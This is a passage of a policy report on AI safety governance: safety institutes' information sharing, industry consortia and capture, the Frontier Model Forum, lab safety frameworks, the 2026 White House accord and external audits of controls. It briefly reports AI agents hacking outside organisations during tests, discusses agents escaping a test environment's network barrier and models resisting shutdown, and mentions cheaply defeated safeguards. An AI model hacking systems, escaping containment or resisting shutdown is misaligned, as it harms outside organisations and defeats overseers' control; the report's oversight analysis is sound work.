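NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) gives a reason for this involvement. It credits the American centre with founding the Network and says the centre will continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" there. A government that wants other countries to adopt its methods has good reason to keep taking part when they write the guidance. NIST does not explain why the centre did not take part in the joint tests.

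The Network's work on methods is therefore more than nominal, and with American help it has produced more in 2026 than in any earlier year. Its testing is closer to nominal. Other members have continued without the United States, some of them in pairs. For example, Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* covers a test with South Korea of whether agents leak data during customer service and office work. But neither the joint exercises nor the pilot, which the Americans helped to lead, tested an unreleased frontier model. Even with American participation, that would not change unless members were willing to tell each other what they find in unreleased models.

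### What institutes should tell each other

Britain and the United States have the most to share, because their institutes test unreleased models from the leading labs. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes that they ask whether each piece of information could contain a company's secrets, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or threaten national security. If both answers are no, the institute should share the information with the whole Network. If either answer is clearly yes, it should withhold the information, or perhaps share it with one trusted ally. If the answers are unclear, it has to decide case by case.

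| Default | Examples | Main consideration |
|---|---|---|
| Share with all members | Lessons from setting up an institute, evaluation standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident | A leak would do little harm |
| Decide case by case | Results on released models, detailed test methods, early research, forecasts of what models will be able to do | Other institutes would learn a lot, but so might a rival or a criminal |
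| Keep back | Results on a model before its release, access to that model, its weights, reports of cyber-attacks on labs | Labs could stop cooperating, and a leak could be serious |

Thurnherr bases the scheme partly on the labs' power to refuse testing. If an institute shared a lab's secrets with ten governments, the lab might not let it test the next model. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, raise the same concern about sharing test results. Thurnherr acknowledges that if institutes gained a legal right to test, keeping the labs happy might matter less and members could share more.

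The three institutes in the pilot could explain their maths scores only because they showed each other their code and logs. Sharing these for a test on biological weapons would spread the test questions and perhaps the techniques for getting dangerous answers out of a model. Comparisons are therefore hardest to check on the tests where a disagreement would matter most. One way round this is for two institutes to run a harmless public test with the same software and settings that they use for the secret one. If their scores match on the public test, a gap on the secret test is less likely to come from faulty scoring programs.

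*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a paper from ISED, the Canadian institute's parent ministry, argues for giving people who use evaluation results enough information to understand and trust the evaluation. It would withhold details such as dangerous test data or successful jailbreaks. An institute could apply this to findings about a named, unreleased model. Suppose the British institute finds that such a model can break into weakly defended company networks. Under Thurnherr's scheme, Japan and Kenya would probably not hear about this before the release, and their companies could be exposed from the first day. Britain could give the other members the conclusion and some defensive advice on the day of release, without the method or details of how the model works. The agreement between the institute and the lab should allow for this.

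### Who should be a member

Sharing is difficult partly because the Network treats all members alike. Adan and colleagues propose three levels of membership. Core members would need an established institute and strong cybersecurity, and would get full voting rights and access to everything the Network shares. Associate members, with newer programmes, would join working groups and see selected material but not vote. Companies, universities and international organisations could be observers on particular projects.

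This would let more countries join without giving all of them sensitive material. It might also allow some Chinese participation, for example by university research centres, which current members would find easier to accept than the Chinese government. Labs would be limited to observer status because a larger role could lead to capture, or at least look like it.

A weakness of the proposal is that a country's level would depend mostly on whether it has an institute. Adan and colleagues expected Britain and the United States to hold permanent places in a small secretariat, and wanted core members to take part in all the Network's activities. The United States would have kept its permanent place despite missing two joint tests. The Network could avoid this by deciding access project by project, sharing a test's full data only with members that help with it and giving the others just the published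 report.

### Whom the Network answers to

The Network has no treaty. In 2024, Adan and colleagues noted that it had no formal procedures for admitting members or making decisions, and described it as more a group of separate bodies than a single organization. If a mistake in the shared guidance led testers in several countries to underestimate a model's dangers, a Kenyan legislator could question Kenyan officials about it but could not require an explanation from the British coordinator or the other governments that had agreed to the text.

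A treaty can give an organisation a firmer legal basis. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, an independent intergovernmental body headquartered there. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among the founders. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that ten founding members are African and 12 are Asian, and also names Brazil, Serbia and Cuba.

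The new organisation has broader aims than the Network, which works on how to test a model. According to the Belt and Road Portal (2026), a Chinese government website, the agreement's aims are international cooperation and global governance, so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". A founding agreement could give the Shanghai organisation clearer rules on who decides and who pays, but the organisation would still answer to its member governments, and a citizen or legislator could question it only through one of them. A treaty for the Network would have the same limitation and could take years to negotiate, while the testing methods it covered changed every few months.

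Legislators can get some of the benefit sooner by questioning their own institute about its work in the Network. Reports on the joint tests list the members that took part, but not why others stayed away. A committee could ask its institute every year why it missed any joint tests, what it shared, what it refused to share, and which of its own tests it changed because of the Network's guidance. British MPs can ask for more while Britain coordinates the Network, including which disagreements between members the published guidance leaves out.

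## Running a consortium without capture by its members

Unlike the members of the Network, which answer to governments, the companies in an industry consortium answer mainly to their shareholders. They usually pay for the consortium, sit on its board and have to follow any standard it sets. This exposes it to capture, in which an oversight body comes to favour the interests of those it oversees or those who fund it.

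A consortium that only pools its members' knowledge oversees nobody, so its members have little to capture. Capture becomes a problem when a government, insurer or court treats the consortium's advice as an independent standard. Founders who hope for such influence should write the membership rules with it in mind.

### How steel companies won a safety vote

The National Fire Protection Association is a private American body whose standards help local governments write building codes. In 1980 its members voted on whether its electrical code should allow plastic conduit, the pipe that protects wiring. Hovenkamp (2026) recounts in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* that makers of steel conduit got together and told their people to vote against plastic whatever its merits.

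According to the Supreme Court's 1988 judgment in *Allied Tube*, the steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and attend its annual meeting, where the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The association's board concluded that the companies had got round its rules without breaking them. It later reversed the decision under threat of antitrust action, and builders now use plastic conduit widely.

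In an earlier case, *Hydrolevel*, companies with representatives in the American Society of Mechanical Engineers used false statements to get the society to disapprove a rival's valve. The Supreme Court held the society itself liable, so a consortium can be held liable for what its members do in its name.

In both cases, members used a safety standard to keep out a rival. The cases are weaker evidence that members will set standards too low for themselves. But court records would probably miss much of this kind of capture, because a company that loses sales has a reason to sue, while people at risk from a lax standard may not know the standard exists.

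Open membership did not protect the fire association, because anyone could buy enough memberships to form a majority. A consortium can prevent this by limiting the share of votes any one industry holds and closing the list of voters some weeks before each vote.

### Seven choices for the founding agreement

| Choice | Members in control | Outsiders in control or able to check |
|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Only labs, which can then discuss secrets more freely | Universities, customers and critics too, so one interest cannot win every vote |
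| Who pays | Members, which is quick and needs no public budget | Public or charitable funders too, so a member's threat to leave matters less |
| Who votes | One seat per member, which makes it easier to recruit labs | A majority of independent directors, who can pass a standard that members dislike |
| Who owns the results | The consortium, which can hold back dangerous material | The researchers, who can publish after a short security review |
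| What rivals discuss | Whatever their lawyers allow, which is flexible | A published list of subjects, with minutes that a regulator can read |
| What it publishes | What the board approves, so members speak frankly in private | Accounts, votes and disagreements, so readers can see who weakened a draft |
| How a member is expelled | A vote of the other members, who know the facts | An independent panel, so rivals cannot use expulsion as a weapon |

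Founders can combine the two columns. For example, labs could exchange details of attacks in a closed group, while a board with an independent majority approved anything the consortium called a standard.

The number of members in a consortium is a poor guide to who controls it. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which works on open standards for AI agents, reached 305 members in less than a year and sorts them into gold, silver and associate tiers. Higher tiers in a consortium usually cost more and often carry more influence. An organisation considering joining a tiered consortium should ask how many board seats each tier fills.

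### What competition law allows rivals to discuss

American antitrust law generally tolerates rivals who set standards together. According to Hovenkamp, courts apply the "rule of reason", under which a challenger must show that the group has market power and that its standard actually limits competition on price or quality. In the leading case, a court upheld a foundation's refusal to approve a manufacturer's commercial refrigerator. The manufacturer could have won by showing that the foundation had discriminated against it, or that the conduct as a whole was plainly anticompetitive and unreasonable.

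The law is much less tolerant of a bare agreement to slow innovation. Hovenkamp's objection is that companies would choose the pace that earned them the most money, which need not be the safest one. A consortium's lawyers might therefore sort the subjects for a meeting like this:

- **Usually acceptable:** methods of attack, the design of tests, formats for reporting results, and criteria for a safe product
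- **Acceptable with care:** an agreement that members will not release a model that fails a shared safety test
- **To be avoided:** prices, customers, wages, planned release dates, and any agreement to slow down that is not tied to a safety standard

Some labs want an antitrust exemption for safety cooperation. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls this request a ruse. Most antitrust experts in an informal U.S. Chamber of Commerce poll (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026) also opposed a formal exemption, although many wanted guidance from the competition agencies. One expert pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

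The experts' preferred tool is the business review letter, which already exists. A consortium describes its plan to the Justice Department, and the department replies with a letter stating whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. Founders could request one before their first meeting, without waiting for Congress. The main drawback is delay, and one respondent asked for "prompt (!)" replies.

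### The Frontier Model Forum's members, money and board

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023, five days after they promised the White House to establish or join such a body. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The forum's *Publications* list, which runs to July 2026, includes no announcement of a new member since then. Thomas (2026) writes in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that xAI was the only major lab outside the forum in April 2026. He evidently meant American labs, since no Chinese company belongs either.

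To join, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The Frontier Model Forum defines these as general-purpose models that outperform everything in wide use for at least 12 months, so a lab somewhat behind the leaders can qualify. The forum's membership criteria also require a company to:

- acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society
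- publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks
- have a review process that can delay or suspend a release
- support safety research, including evaluations by outsiders
- help to fund the forum for at least three years

These criteria cover documents and procedures, so a company could meet them all and still have weak safeguards. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found that attackers could cheaply defeat the safeguards on one model from xAI and one from Google, a founding member.

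The Frontier Model Forum's income was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). If the six members paid equal fees, each would have paid $500,000 in 2025, a trivial sum for companies of their size. UK AISI's budget is more than 20 times the forum's income. Because it has so little money, the forum relies on its members' staff for much of its technical knowledge, which gives the companies influence beyond their fees and votes.

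Each member of the Frontier Model Forum has one seat on its board, and there are no independent directors. Four of the six directors work in policy or public affairs. At its launch, the forum promised an advisory board with a range of backgrounds and perspectives (Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose*), but the annual report does not mention one.

The forum has 501(c)(6) status, the US tax category for business associations, and states that it does not lobby. It has sent five formal comments to the US government since September 2024 and gave evidence to a House subcommittee in June 2026. Answering a government's request for comments is different from lobbying for a bill, but officials should still read the answers as the shared position of six companies.

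### What the forum has produced

By the end of July 2026 the forum had published 18 short issue briefs and five technical reports. The reports explain how to assess a model's dangerous capabilities, define risks and thresholds, choose safeguards, use outside assessors and manage cyber risks. This is practical help for companies writing a safety framework, including smaller labs that do not belong to the forum.

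Eight of the 18 briefs have "preliminary", "early" or "emerging" in the title. The caution is reasonable in a young science, but a preliminary taxonomy contains little that a member could violate, and none of these documents binds members the way a building code binds builders.

The forum has recently become more open to outside comment. In November 2026 it released a framework for rating how serious a jailbreak is. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to the scoring system for ordinary software flaws. Anyone can comment until 21 December, and the forum will consult its members about the replies, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. The announcement includes supportive statements from five members but none from Meta. Meta's absence may not be significant, but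 readers have to guess because the forum does not publish its members' votes.

The forum also runs the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million programme of research grants that began in late 2023. The four founding companies paid into it, along with three charitable funders (the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences) and the individual donor Jaan Tallinn. The first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients, and the second, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11.

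One grant supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measures how well a model can help someone solve practical problems in a virus laboratory. Labs, regulators and academics can all use the test. It is a good example of how a consortium can improve a country's readiness, because the government doesn't have to build its own test.

However, the fund has become less independent. An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, managed the money until it announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The forum then took over, so a body that the labs control now awards grants to people who study the labs' models. It could influence the research by not funding awkward questions, even if it never suppressed a result. An independent panel should choose the remaining projects, and each grant agreement should give the researchers the right to publish. A security reviewer could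 still remove dangerous details, but should have to give reasons and meet a deadline.

### Penalties and expulsion

The forum's published criteria set out what a company must do to join, but they include no penalty for a member that later stops meeting them and no way to expel one. Its private agreements may contain such rules, but rules the public cannot see cannot reassure it. Thomas, who wants Congress to turn the forum into a supervised regulator, notes that it lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight.

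Expulsion is a difficult penalty for any small voluntary body. With six members paying equal fees, the forum would lose a sixth of its income by expelling one, and the expelled company could go on selling its models. It might also stop receiving the other members' warnings about new attacks, which would put its customers in more danger. A consortium therefore needs some milder penalties to use first. A workable procedure might be:

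1. Each member submits evidence every year that it still meets the criteria.
2. An independent reviewer checks the evidence, so that companies do not have to judge a competitor.
3. A member that fails gets written reasons and a fixed time to put things right.
4. If it does not, it loses its vote and the right to advertise its membership, but still gets urgent warnings.
5. As a last resort, an independent panel hears the member's side, decides whether to expel it and publishes the reasons.

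Such a procedure also protects the consortium in court. An expelled company may claim that its rivals used safety as an excuse to damage it, but that claim is harder to sustain if an outsider applied published criteria to every member.

### The American government's consortium

A government can avoid some of these problems by convening the consortium itself. In November 2023 NIST invited organisations to help the new American AI Safety Institute develop guidelines and tests. It received more than 600 letters of interest, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC)*, and more than 200 organisations had joined by February 2024. Founding members included the Frontier Model Forum and METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. No single company or industry could easily have dominated a group this large, and NIST was in charge.

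NIST planned work in nine areas, including tests for harmful capabilities, red-teaming and ways to authenticate digital content. It promised the work would be "open and transparent". But FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the agency did not share records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments. The members first met in person in December 2024, and outsiders heard little more until the relaunch in May 2026.

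The relaunched NIST AI Consortium has six task groups. They work on draft standards for testing, the labelling of AI risks, evaluation methods, weaknesses of language models used in intelligence analysis, templates for documenting AI systems, and chemical and biological security. The chemical and biological security group, which NIST is restarting, is the most relevant to catastrophic risks. NIST also wants the consortium to promote the use of American AI, which could conflict with publishing bad news about American models. In late July 2026, NIST expected activity to resume "in earnest" in August.

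NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* set tight limits on what members can say publicly. Members may describe the consortium only in set wording, which states that NIST does not evaluate or endorse products. They can share NIST's own announcements on social media, but they must send NIST a draft of any opinion article or similar piece for clearance.

The fixed wording makes it harder for a company to present its membership as a mark of safety, and an industry consortium could benefit from copying it. But as written, the rule also prevents members from telling the public that a task group has stopped meeting or that officials have dropped a subject. NIST could ban claims of endorsement and still let members talk about how the consortium is run.

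This consortium is under government control but is no more open than the companies' forum, which has published far more about its own work. In both, the body in charge decides what outsiders learn. A legislator can do more to open up the public one, by asking NIST for minutes, attendance lists and a yearly account of what each task group finished.

### National institutes built from existing bodies

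Some governments have built their national institute as a kind of consortium. France's institute, INESIA, dates from early 2025 and links four public bodies: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computing research institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government unit that analyses digital platforms. INESIA is not a separate legal entity. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and a directorate of the economy ministry steer it together.

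In January 2025, India announced a "hub and spoke" institute, in which a central government programme coordinates work at universities and other research organisations. China's arrangement is looser still. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, brings together institutions such as Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry.

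This design lets a country start quickly, with experienced staff and working laboratories, and avoids a fight over which agency should own the new institute. But it also brings the problem of many hands into a single institute. If INESIA wrongly reported that a model could not help with cyber-attacks, each of its four bodies could tell a parliamentary committee that its own part of the work was sound. Foreign governments may also struggle to tell whether China's association is giving the state's view or that of its researchers.

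The World Internet Conference's readiness assessment would not reveal this weakness, because a country gets credit for having an institution or programme regardless of who runs it. A government can reduce the problem by publishing a short list of which body does what. It should also name one official who signs every joint finding, controls the money for joint work and appears before the legislature to explain mistakes.

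### Weak standards and scarce knowledge

Critics of industry bodies say that members write standards they already meet and that membership makes them look responsible. The Frontier Model Forum's record gives some support to both criticisms. Its board consists entirely of its members' employees, it has announced no penalties, and its launch fulfilled a promise to the White House before it had done any work. Li Jia of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn reports similar doubts from a person who had worked with the forum and said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by setting up a new organisation.

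Defenders reply that nobody else has the necessary knowledge. Thomas points out that much of this knowledge consists of trade secrets or the know-how of lab staff, whom governments struggle to hire. He accepts that capture is a real danger, but argues that it threatens every form of regulation and that technology companies already influence AI policy through opaque lobbying.

Lab employees should help draft and test standards because they have the expertise, but their employers don't need every vote, since independent directors can listen to the same experts before deciding. Labs might refuse to join on those terms, so a founder may have to accept a board controlled by members at first. In that case, the consortium should call its documents advice, and governments should treat them as advice.

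The same question now applies to a second body. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards organisation, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they had wanted federal oversight but are going ahead without it. The organisation would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. Its enforcement powers are still unclear.

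Li reports that the first round of evaluations will probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, although the standards could apply to them later. The founders had not decided who could join. Some people in the industry fear that the new body will become a barrier to entry, especially for open-model developers who don't help write its standards.

Those developers could end up like the plastic conduit makers, with competitors deciding whether their product counts as safe. But stricter rules for open models may be justified, because a developer cannot recall one after release. To tell a justified rule from a self-serving one, outsiders would need to see the evidence for each standard and how each company voted. A government should ask for both before it relies on the new body's standards.

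## Checking a lab's own controls

Until an outside body sets binding standards, each frontier lab decides which dangers to test for, how much risk to accept and when to release a model. Rost included the labs' voluntary commitments among his cases because in practice they govern the most capable systems. A lab is therefore a governing body as well as a company, and anyone scrutinising one should find out who writes its rules and who can overrule the people applying them.

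### From safety framework to release

Under its safety framework, a lab tests whether each new model crosses thresholds for dangerous capabilities and decides what protections the model needs if it does. Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is a well-documented example.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a threshold for models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In one trial of a new model, participants who used it to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic was not sure that the model had crossed the threshold but could no longer rule it out, so it released the model with stricter protections, including filters for weapons-related conversations and tighter security for the model's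 weights.

The framework worked here in that a worrying result led to stronger safeguards. But Anthropic had written the threshold, designed the trial and interpreted the result. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was one of the company's co-founders, had the final say. They had to inform the board but did not need its agreement.

Other labs also leave the decision with executives. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can reject. At Google DeepMind, councils of senior staff review the plan for a model that reaches a threshold. Safety staff can object in all three companies, but the people who hear their objections are also responsible for revenue and keeping up with rivals. A board member can learn a lot by asking for a list of every case in which safety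 staff advised a delay and what the executives did next.

### Who can overrule the executives

Anthropic and OpenAI have each set up a body that is supposed to put the company's mission ahead of its profits. Google DeepMind has no equivalent. The table gives the arrangements as the companies described them between 2023 and 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal check | Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee | Internal councils, under Alphabet's board |
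| Main power | Appoints directors, eventually a majority | The foundation appoints and removes directors; the committee can halt a release | The councils review models and safeguards |
| Who chooses its members | The existing trustees | The foundation's board | Google's managers choose the councils; shareholders elect the board |
| Who can weaken it | A large enough supermajority of shareholders | The foundation's board, within promises made to two state attorneys general | Google |
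| Publicly known use | Appointed directors, including Reed Hastings in 2025 | The board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 | None |

Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company and serve one-year terms. They can influence a release only indirectly, by choosing directors willing to challenge the chief executive. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), the AI safety writer Zach Stein-Perlman complained that the company had not published how large that majority must be. Anthropic has since issued a prospectus for selling shares to the public. Investors should check it for changes to the terms, because new shareholders could change who can assemble a supermajority.

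In November 2023 the directors of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI used their legal right to dismiss Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the directors could not run the company without them. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

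When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. OpenAI also promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have opposed the change, that, among other things, the foundation's safety committee could require safeguards, including halting a release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sat on the foundation's board but not the company's. Nearly all the foundation's other directors sat on both.

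On 28 September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Altman said the company was "pacing our progress". The halt shows that OpenAI will sometimes stop a launch, but it is evidence about the committee only if the committee ordered it. The attorneys general would be well placed to ask whether it did.

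Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose founders hold special shares carrying about half the votes. DeepMind spent years negotiating for more independence, but Google ended the talks in 2021, as *The Wall Street Journal* reported. DeepMind's councils may give good advice, but no outsider appoints them, and Google could abolish them.

OpenAI has the strongest formal check. Its committee can block the release of a particular model, which should be easier than dismissing a chief executive because staff would have less reason to revolt. State officials could also object if OpenAI weakened the committee. However, the committee is not publicly known to have blocked a release against the executives' wishes, so outsiders can't tell whether it would.

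### Revising the frameworks

The labs can rewrite their own rules, and all three did so in 2025 or 2026 without needing anyone else's consent.

OpenAI's April 2025 revision removed persuasion from the capabilities the framework tracks, and OpenAI planned to deal with it through its usage policies instead. The company also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to stay more protective than the rival. Critics objected that the least careful lab could then lower the standard for everyone.

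Google DeepMind mostly added to its framework, extending it in September 2025 to cover harmful manipulation and the risk that a model might resist being shut down. The complaint against the company was that it had not followed its rules. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the usual safety report, and in August 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing it of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google had called the March release experimental, and it published a report some weeks later. But people were already using the model by then, and the report came too late to inform the decision to launch it.

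Anthropic made the largest change. In its original 2023 policy, it promised to pause training if a model's abilities outpaced the company's safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the unconditional version of this promise. It now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, some with outside review, and it separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors kept going. Chris Painter of the non-profit evaluator METR, who had seen a draft, welcomed the emphasis on transparency but worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

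Kaplan's argument is strategically reasonable, since a pause by the most cautious lab might leave the least cautious one in front. But competition was foreseeable in 2023, and a government cannot count a promise as a safeguard if the promise lapses when it becomes hard to keep.

Labs need to revise their frameworks, because a test that was hard in 2023 may now be trivial. Outsiders should therefore check whether a revision changes how the lab measures danger or how much danger it accepts, and when the lab made it. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude some threats from sophisticated insiders, about a week before it first had to meet that standard for Opus 4. The narrower standard may have been more realistic, but because of the timing, outsiders could not tell whether the company had changed its mind about the threat or had run out of time to meet the original standard.

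A board could guard against this with a rule that no change to a threshold or safeguard may apply to a model the lab has already begun to test. The lab could also publish proposed changes some weeks ahead, with the old and new wording side by side. California already requires large developers to publish a changed framework, with reasons, within 30 days, but the public learns about the revision only after the lab has made it.

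### How companies kept their promises of 2023

The labs' earlier promises to the White House provide some evidence of how well voluntary commitments work. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies, the seven original signatories and nine that joined later, on the eight pledges first made in July 2023. The researchers broke each pledge into specific actions and looked for public evidence that the company had taken them.

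OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. Companies scored lowest on protecting unreleased model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

Like the 24-country assessment, these scores depend on public evidence, so a company that protects its weights well but does not disclose its methods would score badly. Several of the 16 companies do not build frontier models, so the average says little about the leading labs. The study is much better evidence that the public cannot check the companies' promises than that the companies break them. A confidential audit could help with weight security in particular, because an auditor could inspect the defences and publish only the conclusion.

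### The accord of 29 September 2026

The next set of promises did include an auditor. President Trump met technology executives at the White House on 29 September 2026, after several labs had admitted that their AI agents had hacked outside organisations during tests. He and the heads of six companies signed a one-page document. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) gives its name as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", but it is also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI.

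The six company signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft did not sign, although it develops its own models and owns stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. Each signatory agreed to four layers of control, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length:

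1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team.** The team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection are working as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
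3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider assesses whether the same controls are working as intended.
4. **A board committee.** An independent committee of directors oversees the work and receives reports from the teams running the controls and from the internal and external auditors.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and share good practice. According to *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives* (Singh, 2026), the document leaves open turning the steps into law "over time".

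Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nothing in it makes a company liable for breaking it. Eric Barbry, a French lawyer quoted in AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), asked, "Who will punish companies if they fail to comply with these principles?" He still thought that companies could not simply ignore such a code while calls for regulation were growing. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump expected the companies to police each other because their businesses would be at stake if something went wrong. Musk described the arrangement as "grading each other's homework".

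The layers follow a sensible design that banks and listed companies already use. Someone other than the people who run a control should also check it, and should be able to reach the board without going through the executives. NPR notes that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

The weak point is the phrase "as intended", because the company decides what is intended. If a lab intends to review 1% of its agents' activity records, an auditor could confirm that it does so and give it a clean report, even if 1% is far too little to catch an agent breaking into another company's computers. To object, the auditor would need a standard that the lab didn't set. The accord also doesn't require a lab to delay a release after a bad report.

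A board committee may also be less independent than it sounds. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who displease him. Ordinary corporate rules would still count a director as independent if they had no job at the company and did no business with it.

### What the signatories have done since

Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission is a vice chair. The task force had adopted a charter by mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It met the six companies on 3 December and agreed the first dates, which Stan sets out.

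By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have the independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

No signatory appeared to have named its auditor by early December, and auditors have no deadline for finishing. An auditor hired in December would have no agreed internal standards to work from until the end of January. The board committee may meet by then, so its first review will probably rest on what the company's own staff tell it.

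The auditor's job has become less clear as well. In September the companies promised an assessment of whether their controls worked. In December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House described someone hired "to monitor model safety". An auditor judges a company from outside, so a firm that also did the continuing work of monitoring inside it would end up checking its own work. Each company should state whether it has hired an auditor or a monitor.

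The task force will reportedly communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Neither Nvidia nor SpaceX is on the forum's membership list, so they would have to join or rely on a body their competitors run.

### How an external audit would work

The accord's signatories have not defined who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with very different amounts of scrutiny, as Avani Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Her criticism is fair, although she runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits, and so has a commercial interest in demand for them.

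Suppose a lab hires a firm to audit one important control, the barrier that stops AI agents under test from reaching the open internet. The lab and the auditor have to settle five matters in the contract.

An audit's scope is the systems and months the auditor examines. If the scope includes the main test environment but leaves out one that a research team built for itself, the auditor could honestly report no problems while agents escaped from the team's environment. The audit report should therefore list what the auditor left out.

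To check that a barrier works, an auditor would need **access** to network records, the configuration of the test machines, and private conversations with the engineers who sometimes switch the barrier off. The lab's policy would show only that the barrier is supposed to exist. Ideally the auditor would also try to get through it.

**The standard** is the set of written criteria the auditor uses to judge what it finds. One criterion might be that no test machine can open an outside connection without two people's approval. Without such criteria, two competent auditors could inspect the same barrier and disagree about whether it was good enough.

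**The opinion** is the auditor's conclusion. Financial auditors can give a clean opinion, a qualified one that names exceptions, an adverse one, or none if they did not get enough evidence. The last option is especially important for AI because it lets an auditor refuse to reassure the public when a lab has withheld information.

The board committee should get the full report. The public could get a version with the scope, the standard, the opinion and the serious findings, but without details that would help an attacker.

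Auditors of computer security also distinguish a well-designed control from one that people follow. In SOC 2 reports, which are common in America, a Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date, and a Type 2 report covers how they worked over several months. A lab that hired an auditor on 31 December could have a Type 1 report early in 2027 but would have to wait until at least the spring for a meaningful Type 2 report. Customers should ask which kind they are reading, since the accidents of 2026 happened at companies that already had security policies.

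Few firms have all the skills for this work. Desai distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, from assurance professionals, who know how to test a company's controls and evidence. The American accountants' institute and the company AIUC recently combined both kinds of expertise in a product for AI agents, with technical retests every quarter. The product is designed for businesses that sell or use agents, so a lab training a frontier model would need a deeper examination.

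### Assurance levels and the record of METR

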